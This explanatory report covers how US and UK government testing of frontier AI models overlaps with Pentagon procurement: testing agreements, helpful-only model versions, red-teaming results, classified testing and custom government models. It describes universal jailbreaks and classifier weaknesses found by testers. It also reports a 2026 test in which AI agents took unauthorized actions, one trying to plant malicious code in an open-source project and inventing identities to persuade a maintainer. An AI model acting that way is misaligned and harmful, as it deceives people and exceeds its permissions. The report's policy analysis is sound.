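# How government safety testing of AI models and defense procurement from AI labs became entangled

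## Testing a model and buying a model

Governments test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, often before the public can use them, and also buy models for government work, including military and intelligence work. In November 2023, Britain launched an institution to do this testing, and the United States said it would establish its own. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed large contracts with OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and xAI. By May 2026, all four companies also had agreements with the American testing body, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The American government therefore now both tests and buys these companies' models, and people disagree about how much harm this does.

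The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK government acknowledged in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that people disagree about what the term means. The companies that build these models are usually called labs.

### Two jobs

A tester wants to know whether a model is dangerous. Evaluators might ask it to find exploitable flaws in software or troubleshoot a step in making a biological weapon, then measure how much it helps. They also attack the safeguards (training, filters and monitoring) that stop it from helping with prohibited tasks. Labs often give the American testers versions with those safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST confirmed in May 2026. This shows testers what an attacker could get from the model after beating the safeguards, but it also means they may hold a more dangerous version than any customer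 will.

The tester usually cannot stop a release. The UK government wrote in 2023 that its institute was not a regulator, would not take responsibility for release decisions and would not declare any system safe. Such a tester is useful mainly for its findings, so testing loses most of its value if evaluators soften them to please a minister or stay on good terms with a lab. That is why ministers stressed independence at the start. They wanted to stop developers "marking their own homework", in the words of the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

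A buyer wants to know whether the model is useful, and also wants to get it soon and have it follow instructions. Suppose an officer who plans defenses against chemical attack asks how a nerve agent would spread through a ventilation system. If the model refuses, the tester may reasonably record that the safeguard works, and the officer may just as reasonably conclude that the model is no use for the job.

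Buyers and testers also share some interests. A military that relies on a model has its own reasons to want to know about its flaws, because a model that invents facts or carries a hidden backdoor can get soldiers killed. The two disagree more narrowly, over how much value to place on a model's refusals, how long to wait for testing, and who else may read the results.

Besides its safeguards, a lab has a usage policy, its written rules on what customers may do with its models. OpenAI, for example, may suspend customers who break its *Usage policies*, and it separately trains its models to refuse harmful instructions. A lab can relax one without changing the other, so a model may still refuse a task that a contract permits, or comply with a request that the policy forbids. In the second case, the lab can enforce its policy only if someone notices the violation.

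Noticing is harder on a classified network. These computer systems hold secret information, have no open connection to the internet and admit only people with security clearances, so most of a lab's staff cannot look inside one. The Pentagon also runs a less restricted service, GenAI.mil. According to CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, it offers Pentagon employees AI tools certified for controlled unclassified information, a category of sensitive material below secret.

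The 2025 purchases used other transaction agreements, which are US prototype contracts that are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. They are called "other" because they are not normal procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. They appeal to buyers in a hurry because they are fast and their terms can be negotiated case by case.

### Who answers to whom

Four public bodies do most of the work described here. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American civilian testing body. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department, and so answers to the commerce secretary. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and answers to the technology secretary.

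The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense, intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's most sensitive systems. In June 2026, President Trump gave it a role in overseeing frontier models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) assigns the duty to "the Secretary of War, through the Director of NSA". The agency also advocates the use of AI. According to the NSA's web page *Super Intelligence Security Center*, its AI security unit is meant to promote the secure development, integration and adoption of AI in national security systems and the defense industry.

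The buyer is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO, which signed the 2025 contracts. Its chief, Cameron Stanley, came from Amazon Web Services and is responsible for speeding up the military's adoption of AI, according to CDAO's *Leadership*. The office once reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, placed it under the department's research and engineering chief, saying this would drive AI adoption. Some analysts feared that the move would weaken the office, but Andrew Mapes, one of its senior officials, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it could now move much faster.

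The reporting lines of the NSA and CDAO meet at the secretary of defense, and CAISI's line joins theirs only at the president. A disagreement between CAISI and the Pentagon's buyers is therefore between two departments, each with its own cabinet secretary. If the NSA found a fault in a model that CDAO badly wanted, the secretary of defense could settle the matter alone.

Official documents may use different names for the same department or technology. Since September 2025 the Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second title. A year later Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though the order kept the legal definition. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that agencies have followed the order unevenly.

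### From safety to security

On 1 November 2023 the Biden administration said it would establish a US AI Safety Institute (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). The institute would lead the government's evaluation of the most advanced models, with help from universities, companies and civil society groups. Britain launched its own institute the next day, at the close of an international summit at Bletchley Park, and the UK government called it the world's first.

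The founders of the British institute considered the line between testing AI and using it. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had studied safety, looked for new uses of AI in the public sector, and worked to strengthen the country's AI capabilities. Only the safety research and evaluations moved to the new institute, while the other work stayed in the science department, as the UK government explained in the institute's founding paper. This separated the work into two offices of the same ministry, but the separation was incomplete from the beginning, because the government also promised in the paper that the institute would draw on specialists from defense and national security.

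Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025. On 14 February, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out a new emphasis on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's concerns. The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, to assess risks from frontier AI. The same release announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A different unit had negotiated the agreement, which concerned civilian work, but the government announced it alongside the changes to the institute that tested Anthropic's models.

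On 3 June the American institute dropped "safety" from its name and became CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had gone on "under the guise of national security". He told CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was to develop its methods with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others. Lutnick also gave it a task outside testing, which was to guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad.

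Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that security had been the focus from the start. The founding paper partly supports Hogarth's claim, since weapons and cybercrime headed its list of early priorities, but the list also included bias and effects on democracy. In America, many expected CAISI to turn from safety to promoting AI, but it kept evaluating models, as Axios noted, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The testing that remained was narrower in scope and largely covered what interests defense and intelligence agencies most. For example, if an evaluator finds that a model can break into computer systems, a cyber agency may want to use that hazardous ability.

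### The labs drop their bans

Over roughly the same period, two of the labs withdrew public promises to stay out of certain military work. Google made its promise in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to help weapons systems identify targets. In a post, Google listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", but said it would keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

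Google removed both prohibitions on 4 February 2025, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In *Responsible AI*, the post that accompanied the change, two Google executives pointed to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead in it, with companies and governments working together to support national security. Google kept versions of two commitments from the 2018 text, to weigh benefits against risks and to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Both leave more room for interpretation than the prohibitions did.

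OpenAI had changed its usage policy a year earlier, on 10 January 2024. The old policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare", as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) documented. The new version barred users from harming others, with developing or using weapons as an example, and no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and room for national security projects such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, saw a shift from prohibiting an activity to asking whether it was lawful, which is a much weaker limit on an army. It is less clear how strong the old ban had been, since OpenAI would not tell reporters the year before whether it meant to enforce it.

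Eighteen months after OpenAI's change and five months after Google's, both companies signed with CDAO, in contracts worth up to $200 million each.

### Four claims and a reply

The worry about all this is really several worries, and one can be right where another is wrong. Four claims need separate evidence.

1. Testing access turns into operational use. A lab hands over an unreleased model so that officials can look for dangers, and the officials, or colleagues down the corridor, put it to work. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), from a research group critical of the industry, treats the British tester's partnership with the defense laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military use. The government had announced a partnership to assess risks, so the inference needs more support than the announcement gives it. The NSA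 makes the suspicion easier to understand. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that it wants "access to all the models", in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), and a tester and a user could both say that.

2. Contracts weaken safeguards. A lab that wants military revenue loosens its usage policy, or trains fewer refusals into the version it sells to the government. Some loosening may be harmless, as with the officer and the nerve agent. The claim becomes serious if the limits that disappear were the only check on what the state does with the model, or if the looser habits spread to the versions everyone else gets.

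3. Secrecy removes outside scrutiny. Independent scientists cannot find the mistakes in a classified evaluation, and voters cannot learn that a government knew of a danger and kept quiet. Procurement has the same trouble. To see the 2025 contracts, reporters had to sue, and many of the more than 400 pages they obtained were heavily redacted, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

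4. Testers and labs come to depend on each other. CAISI gets its models through voluntary agreements, so an evaluator who angers a lab risks losing access, while the lab wants the goodwill of a government that is also its customer. Under the 2025 contracts the labs even help the Pentagon to forecast the risks of their own future models, which Khlaaf calls a conflict of interest. People move between the two sides as well, though not always smoothly. Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, reportedly lost the top job at CAISI after four days.

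Those who favor a large role for the security agencies reply that nobody else has the knowledge and authority to test well. The argument about knowledge is a good one, because judging whether a model's advice would help someone build a chemical weapon requires knowing which steps are hard, and governments keep much of that secret. The UK government wrote in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations that touch on national security.

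But even if only governments can do this testing, it doesn't have to be done by security agencies. Britain gave the job to a civilian institute that borrows specialists from defense, and NIST describes a similar arrangement at CAISI, where experts from across government can join the evaluations. Security agencies don't have much more authority to test models either, at least in America, where the testing program in which the NSA took a leading role in 2026 is also voluntary. The case for giving them the tests depends on showing that borrowed experts are not enough, and even then it would cover only some of the dangers. The British institute's first list of priorities also included models that deceive their operators or copy themselves without permission, and testing for either requires few state secrets.

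## How governments test models before release

No federal law requires an American lab to show the government a model before releasing it, so every evaluation starts with an agreement. CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, signed the first two agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each lab would give the institute access to its major new models before and after release. The institute would work with the labs on how to measure and reduce the risks, and would suggest improvements together with its British counterpart. Such memoranda have no legal force, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024), so either side can withdraw.

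On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind (Google's AI lab), Microsoft and xAI as partners. It said it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, a list of more than 90 policies that the White House published in July 2025. The government has not disclosed the detailed terms, but the two announcements describe different purposes. The 2024 announcement covered safety risks and ways to mitigate them. In 2026, NIST wrote that the agreements would also give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of "the state of international AI competition", although evaluators who only want to know whether a model is dangerous have little need to compare it with foreign rivals.

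CAISI's memoranda give it "privileged access" to models before and after deployment, according to NIST's slides for an advisory committee (2026). CAISI shares its results in confidence to improve safeguards and testing methods. The labs also waive their terms of service so that testers may attack the models. Without the waiver, an official who tried to trick a model into giving weapons advice could be breaking the lab's rules.

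Besides keeping the government's goodwill as a customer, labs that volunteer get skilled attackers to look for flaws in their models. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) adds that labs have a commercial reason to take part, because participants help define what counts as safe AI and talk of national security risk raises demand for security products. The article also notes that CAISI has no permanent legal standing, so its existence depends on the administration.

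### Handing over the model

Testers usually get more than the version the public will use. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both institutes versions ranging from models with no safeguards to models with all of them. Some were "helpful-only" models, which follow instructions without the usual refusals.

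Testing a model with and without its safeguards lets evaluators measure its dangerous knowledge separately from the strength of those safeguards. Suppose a model gives useful answers to 80 of 100 dangerous questions without safeguards and to two with them. From the first result, officials can estimate how much the model would help someone who stole it or found a reliable way around its safeguards. From the second, they can judge how well the safeguards work today. A tester who saw only the protected version would not know whether the model lacked the knowledge or the safeguards were blocking its answers.

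The labs also handed over information that no outside attacker would have. Anthropic supplied the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and live scores from its filters. OpenAI let UK AISI read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). This access speeds up the search for flaws but makes the results harder to interpret. A long list of flaws may reflect the access more than a weak product, because some of the failures the institute found would have been much harder for an ordinary attacker to reach.

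### Who does the testing

CAISI is too small to do all this alone. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. In November 2026 it had no permanent director and had recently changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

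It therefore borrows people from other agencies. On 20 November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members. They included ten of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, and the National Institutes of Health, from the Department of Health and Human Services. The Pentagon's representatives included the NSA and CDAO. CDAO had therefore belonged to the testing group for eight months when it signed contracts with four labs in July 2025.

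The taskforce's members lend experts and equipment, develop new tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weak points. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. The taskforce covers subjects one would expect in safety testing, including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, but it also covers "conventional military capabilities". A government may want to know whether a model could help a hostile army plan an attack, and its own army would be just as interested in the result.

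It is hard to establish how much the Pentagon's members do in a given test, because NIST's announcement of the 2026 agreements doesn't name the agencies that handled particular models. CDAO's membership means that the buyer belongs to the group, but procurement officials may not take part in evaluations. A department as large as the Pentagon could send safety specialists who never see a contract.

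### The classified setting

The 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments, which some tests need because of the questions they include. To grade a model's answer about nuclear weapon design, the grader must know the correct answer, and a computer that holds both the question and the answer key must meet the rules for nuclear secrets. The model's answer may also be classified if it is correct.

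The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after American nuclear weapons, began such tests in April 2024. Its staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to see whether people could use the models to help develop weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed that these safety tests were the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Axios thought that the work would help lead to similar partnerships with other agencies.

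### Feedback and publication

Evaluators send their findings to the lab in confidence. The lab fixes what it can, and the evaluators test again. While UK AISI was testing OpenAI's safeguards in 2025, the two teams met about once a week. Anthropic was in daily contact with its government evaluators at critical moments. The evaluators have no power to stop a release, so a lab can ignore a finding it disagrees with.

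The public sees very little of this testing. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. It has published reports on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. It has also published research on AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. This research covers how agents cheat in evaluations and how attackers can hijack them, and the hijacking work included improved testing code for others to use. American models are covered by the promise of confidentiality, which was part of CAISI's arrangement with the labs it tests from the start. In the summer of 2026, CAISI stopped publishing its reports altogether.

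OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies being tested, published the fullest public accounts of the joint tests on their own websites in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same. Both institutes endorsed the companies' accounts by referring readers to them, which gives them some credibility. But readers can learn only about the flaws a lab chose to describe, and labs obviously prefer to describe flaws they have already fixed.

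### What testing has found

Those accounts do contain solid results. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The evaluators found two previously unknown weaknesses, which they first thought were useless to an attacker. They later combined them with another kind of attack, and the combination worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

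UK AISI tested whether people could get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May to August 2025, it sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by training its filters further or changing its enforcement. The institute mainly looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat the safeguards on almost any forbidden request. By the end it was still possible to find one, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and triggered many alerts, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. According to OpenAI, the institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Neither side published before-and-after measurements, so it is hard to tell how much they improved.

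Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate filters that screen for attempts to break through a model's defenses, before and after the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found several kinds of weakness. Anthropic decided that a simple repair would not fix one of them, so it restructured the safeguard to address the whole class of attack.

In 2026, UK AISI tested the cyber abilities of AI agents with internet access on and the labs' cyber safeguards off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions, 17 of which involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code,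 and investigators found no harm outside the test. Anthropic said that failures in both security controls and the model's behavior had contributed, and it paused some external cyber evaluations.

UK AISI pointed out that its setup did not reflect commercial use. The episode is still a good argument for testing before release, because an institute that tested only the product with its safeguards in place might have missed the behavior. It also shows a risk of testing with reduced safeguards. The evaluators had created a system more dangerous than anything on sale and connected it to the internet, and a volunteer on an outside software project ended up helping to contain it.

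### A classifier for nuclear questions

After a year of red-teaming by the NNSA, the agency and Anthropic also built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about power stations, medicine or policy.

Because the NNSA could not tell Anthropic everything it knew about weapons, it wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. It could not give the NNSA its users' conversations, so it generated artificial ones to test the classifier. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's labels matched the correct ones, and Anthropic made adjustments and repeated the process.

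Anthropic reported that in preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the artificial weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all conversations correctly. Since there were no false alarms, the 3.8% it labeled wrongly were all missed weapons queries. It missed 5.2% of the weapons queries, so these must have made up nearly three-quarters of the test conversations (3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 0.73). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. If the published figures come from a set of about that size, only about 80 conversations were harmless, and a classifier with a true false alarm rate of about 3% could still raise none in a sample that small.

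That matters because almost all real conversations are harmless. Suppose ten in a million are dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. It would catch nine or ten dangerous conversations and raise about a thousand false alarms. Anthropic saw false alarms when it tried the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, cleared those conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

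Anthropic called the classifier an experimental addition and gave no error rates for real use, so its practical value remains uncertain. It is more convincing as an example of cooperation, because the agency contributed knowledge that no private company could lawfully have gathered itself, and Anthropic offered to share the resulting safeguard with its competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

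### The case for security agencies as testers

The nuclear classifier is the best evidence that security agencies have knowledge other testers lack. They also have staff with security clearances, and buildings and computers approved for classified information. Anthropic, which was well placed to compare government testers with private ones, singled out the government's expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and the study of likely attackers.

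There are also reasons to keep some tests secret, even from well-meaning outsiders. A detailed public test on making a weapon would reveal which steps are hard, and a lab that knew the questions in advance could train its model to do well on them without making it safer.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told officials to build and maintain evaluations related to national security. *After Mythos*, a 2026 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, went further and supported classified testing with access before release. Several of its recommendations were taken up that June, when President Trump ordered a classified benchmark (a standard test) for the cyber abilities of frontier models. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models pass a secret threshold of cyber capability and so count as "covered frontier models". Labs may then choose to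 give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien collected the institute's views. Brianna Rosen, who directs its research on frontier security, welcomed the classified benchmark as a step toward managing the risks more systematically as agencies put advanced models into sensitive government systems. Theo Bearman wanted evaluators to use the full 30 days and favored longer access in general. He argued that outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time labs allowed them, and that more time would also help labs design and install remedies. Joe O'Brien added that the NSA should consider models that a lab uses internally and never means to release, since labs often use their strongest models long before the public does.

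The same analysts had reservations that weaken the case for leaving the work to security agencies alone. Bearman noted that the benchmarking has no apparent role for independent evaluators and doubted that government staff could keep up with the number of new models. He proposed standards that would give qualified outsiders access too. O'Brien warned that the government is short of AI security specialists and that hiring and clearances move slowly. Security agencies have plenty of people with clearances, but those people may not be able to analyze a language model in depth. Rosen wanted a balance between secrecy, transparency and oversight by Congress. The White House completed its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

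Among the published results, only the nuclear work clearly depended on state secrets. Two civilian institutes found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent and in Anthropic's filters, using skills in machine learning and ordinary cybersecurity. Officials generally can't publish work that requires secrets, so the public record will always make security agencies look less useful than they are, and nobody outside government can say how much they add. But this limit on the evidence only supports giving them the tests that need their secrets.

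### The British variant

UK AISI does the same kind of testing from inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also signs agreements about using the labs' products. DSIT's February 2025 memorandum with Anthropic was mainly about how Claude could help people find government information and services online. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and Anthropic said the project built on the memorandum.

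The UK government's July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI covers both testing and adoption. It includes the use of advanced models across government and the private sector, possible investment in infrastructure, and a larger partnership between OpenAI and UK AISI, which may include a new program for sharing technical information. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* states that it is voluntary, has no legal force and does not prejudice future procurement decisions. Officials were already using OpenAI's GPT-4o model in Consult, a tool that sorts the public's responses to government consultations, according to DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. TechRepublic's *UK Deepens Ties With OpenAI to Compete With US & China* reports that the government hoped to bring similar tools to other services, including justice and defence.

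A single document has practical advantages. A department about to offer a model to millions of citizens ought to hear from the people who tested it, and a lab that wants government business has a reason to stay on good terms with the testers. The danger is that a minister who has announced a partnership with a company also oversees the institute that tests its model, and will not want that institute to report that the model misbehaves.

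Some evidence suggests that the British testers have resisted any pressure to protect their department's supplier. UK AISI reported misbehavior by Claude Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026, after its department, DSIT, had chosen Anthropic for the GOV.UK project. One case can't settle the matter, but an institute protecting that supplier would have had good reason not to report the misbehavior.

The more serious threat to the institute's work in 2026 came from Washington. In early September, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had let it test Mythos 5. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that later that month the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until American officials had tested them. A senior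 US official said the companies were American and this had been the policy for every new frontier model. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners.

The administration reversed its request in October. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). A year earlier, the two governments had promised to strengthen the partnership between their institutes and exchange staff, in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain on technology. UK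 AISI has eight times CAISI's funding and a good record of finding flaws, but it still gets its models from foreign companies, whose government can ask them to stop supplying them.

### Where a test gives a buyer something too

The US government asked for early access to models so that it could start securing the country's systems sooner. Pre-release testing offers several benefits like this to people who don't work on safety.

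Government testing begins when a lab hands over a version of its model. A version that doesn't refuse requests would be useful to an officer planning defenses against chemical attack as well as to an evaluator. In its announcements and slides, NIST says the access is for evaluation and research, but it mentions no rule that would prevent others in government from using the model.

The tests then produce a ranking that a cyber agency could use to learn which model is best at breaking into computers. Whoever measures this ability first is best placed to use it, for good or ill. Defenders can use it too. Narayan said in October that two British pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots in government systems.

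Testers also learn how to defeat a lab's safeguards, and until the lab fixes a flaw, they know about a risk that users don't. OpenAI fixed the flaw in ChatGPT Agent about a day after CAISI reported it, and nothing suggests that anyone in government exploited it. But people worldwide use these products, including some whom intelligence agencies would like to watch, and an evaluator with a colleague in such an agency could be pressured to delay reporting a flaw.

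The time before release is also valuable for defensive use. Bearman, who supported more careful testing, argued that agencies should make full use of their 30 days for evaluation, but he also expected the government to be using the model for defensive purposes during that period.

The last step is to share the results. In its March 2026 slides, NIST listed passing findings to partners in the national security community "for use in their mission space" as the third of three goals for the TRAINS Taskforce. CISA could use those findings to warn power companies about a new kind of attack, and CDAO could use the same findings to decide which lab's model to buy.

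## AI models made for government users

The model that an agency buys may differ from the one that evaluators tested. Labs sell governments specialized versions of their commercial models that run on separate computers. A lab may also change the contract terms, the filters around the model or the model's behavior, and some versions refuse fewer requests. Versions that differ only in where they run raise few new safety questions, but those that also behave differently raise harder ones.

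### Where the model runs

In January 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov, which agencies could run in their own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud, managing security and privacy themselves. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), it offered GPT-4o, then the company's flagship model, under the same usage policies as OpenAI's other services. Most of what testers knew about GPT-4o should therefore have applied to ChatGPT Gov too.

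Monitoring may not carry over easily to government models. OpenAI's biological safeguards depended partly on alerts that let the company ban attackers. If an agency runs the same model on its own computers and the lab can't see the conversations, that protection is lost unless the agency does its own monitoring.

Sensitive material requires more separation. The Pentagon rates cloud systems by "Impact Level", and Level 5 is the highest for sensitive but unclassified information (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT Mil, the version of ChatGPT for the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service, is cleared for Level 5. Work on it began in February 2026, and the Pentagon launched it on 31 August.

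Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) describes what such preparation involves. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, builds the model's environment. The work also includes finding computing power, tracking what each user may see and compiling the data the model will use. The NSA looks for ways an attacker could break into the environment or the model could get out of it.

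Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its model, Claude, on classified networks and the first to supply custom models to national security customers, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*.

### How the behavior changes

Anthropic announced Claude Gov, its custom models for national security agencies, in June 2025, when agencies were already using them. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) lists four improvements. The models refuse less when they work with classified information, understand intelligence and defense documents better, know more of the languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better for intelligence analysts.

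Government models differ from public ones mostly in added skills, and only the change in what they refuse affects the safeguards. For example, a public model might decline to translate an intercepted letter in which a militia discusses buying explosives, either because the letter is marked secret or because of its subject. An intelligence analyst has a good reason to want the translation, and providing it doesn't help the militia.

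Nine months later, Anthropic described a wider change. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which it filed in March when it sued the government, states that Claude Gov was less prone to refuse requests that Anthropic would prohibit for civilians, including requests involving military operations, threat analysis and classified documents. Both descriptions may refer to the same training, since almost everything an intelligence agency does involves classified information. Anthropic also had a reason to stress the point in court, because it wanted to show how far it had accommodated the military before their dispute.

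Neither description specifies which requests the models still refuse. Anthropic did say that it had not trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight.

Anthropic also publishes *Claude's Constitution*, a long account of how it wants Claude to think and behave. The company writes that the document is for its "mainline, general-access" models and that some specialized models "don't fully fit" it. The passage doesn't name Claude Gov and may refer to other products. Still, readers can't assume that the constitution describes the Claude that an intelligence officer uses.

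Other labs have also offered custom models but described them in less detail. In June 2025 OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Government, which brought ChatGPT Gov and its other government work under one name and included custom models for national security "on a limited basis". A month later xAI (2025) announced xAI for Government, which included custom models for national security and science and engineers with security clearances. xAI also promised that its models would soon be available in classified environments. Neither company explained how a custom model would behave differently from the public one.

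### Exceptions to the usage policy

Labs also have to change their terms, because an agency can't use a model for tasks its contract forbids, even if the model would perform them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars customers from developing weapons, writing targeting software, managing a battlefield or tracking people without their consent, all of which are ordinary work for an army or a spy agency. The policy therefore lets Anthropic tailor its restrictions in contracts to a government customer's mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judges that the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate.

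The early exceptions were narrow. In 2024 Anthropic let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. According to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, the bans on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations remained. The exceptions applied only to models at level 2 on the company's safety scale, on which higher levels require stronger protections.

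The current clause has no such ceiling, and it doesn't name the customers or the permitted uses. Those uses have grown, and in its complaint Anthropic listed software work for offensive cyber operations among Claude's defense applications. The ban on "malicious" cyber operations may never have covered lawful offensive ones, but outsiders can no longer check what is allowed against a published list, as they could with the 2024 exceptions.

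OpenAI has loosened its language too. In June 2025 it said that every use under its new Pentagon contract must be consistent with its usage policies. By February 2026, its *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* described safeguards "supporting all lawful uses". Such safeguards are hard to build because a model receives the text of a request and perhaps the sender's identity, but can't check whether a commander or a court has authorized the work. A model that must never block a lawful request will therefore have to allow some unlawful ones.

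According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the Pentagon may use the company's system in classified work for all lawful purposes, but only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs the safety filters and can update them. OpenAI also said it was not supplying models with "guardrails off" or without safety training.

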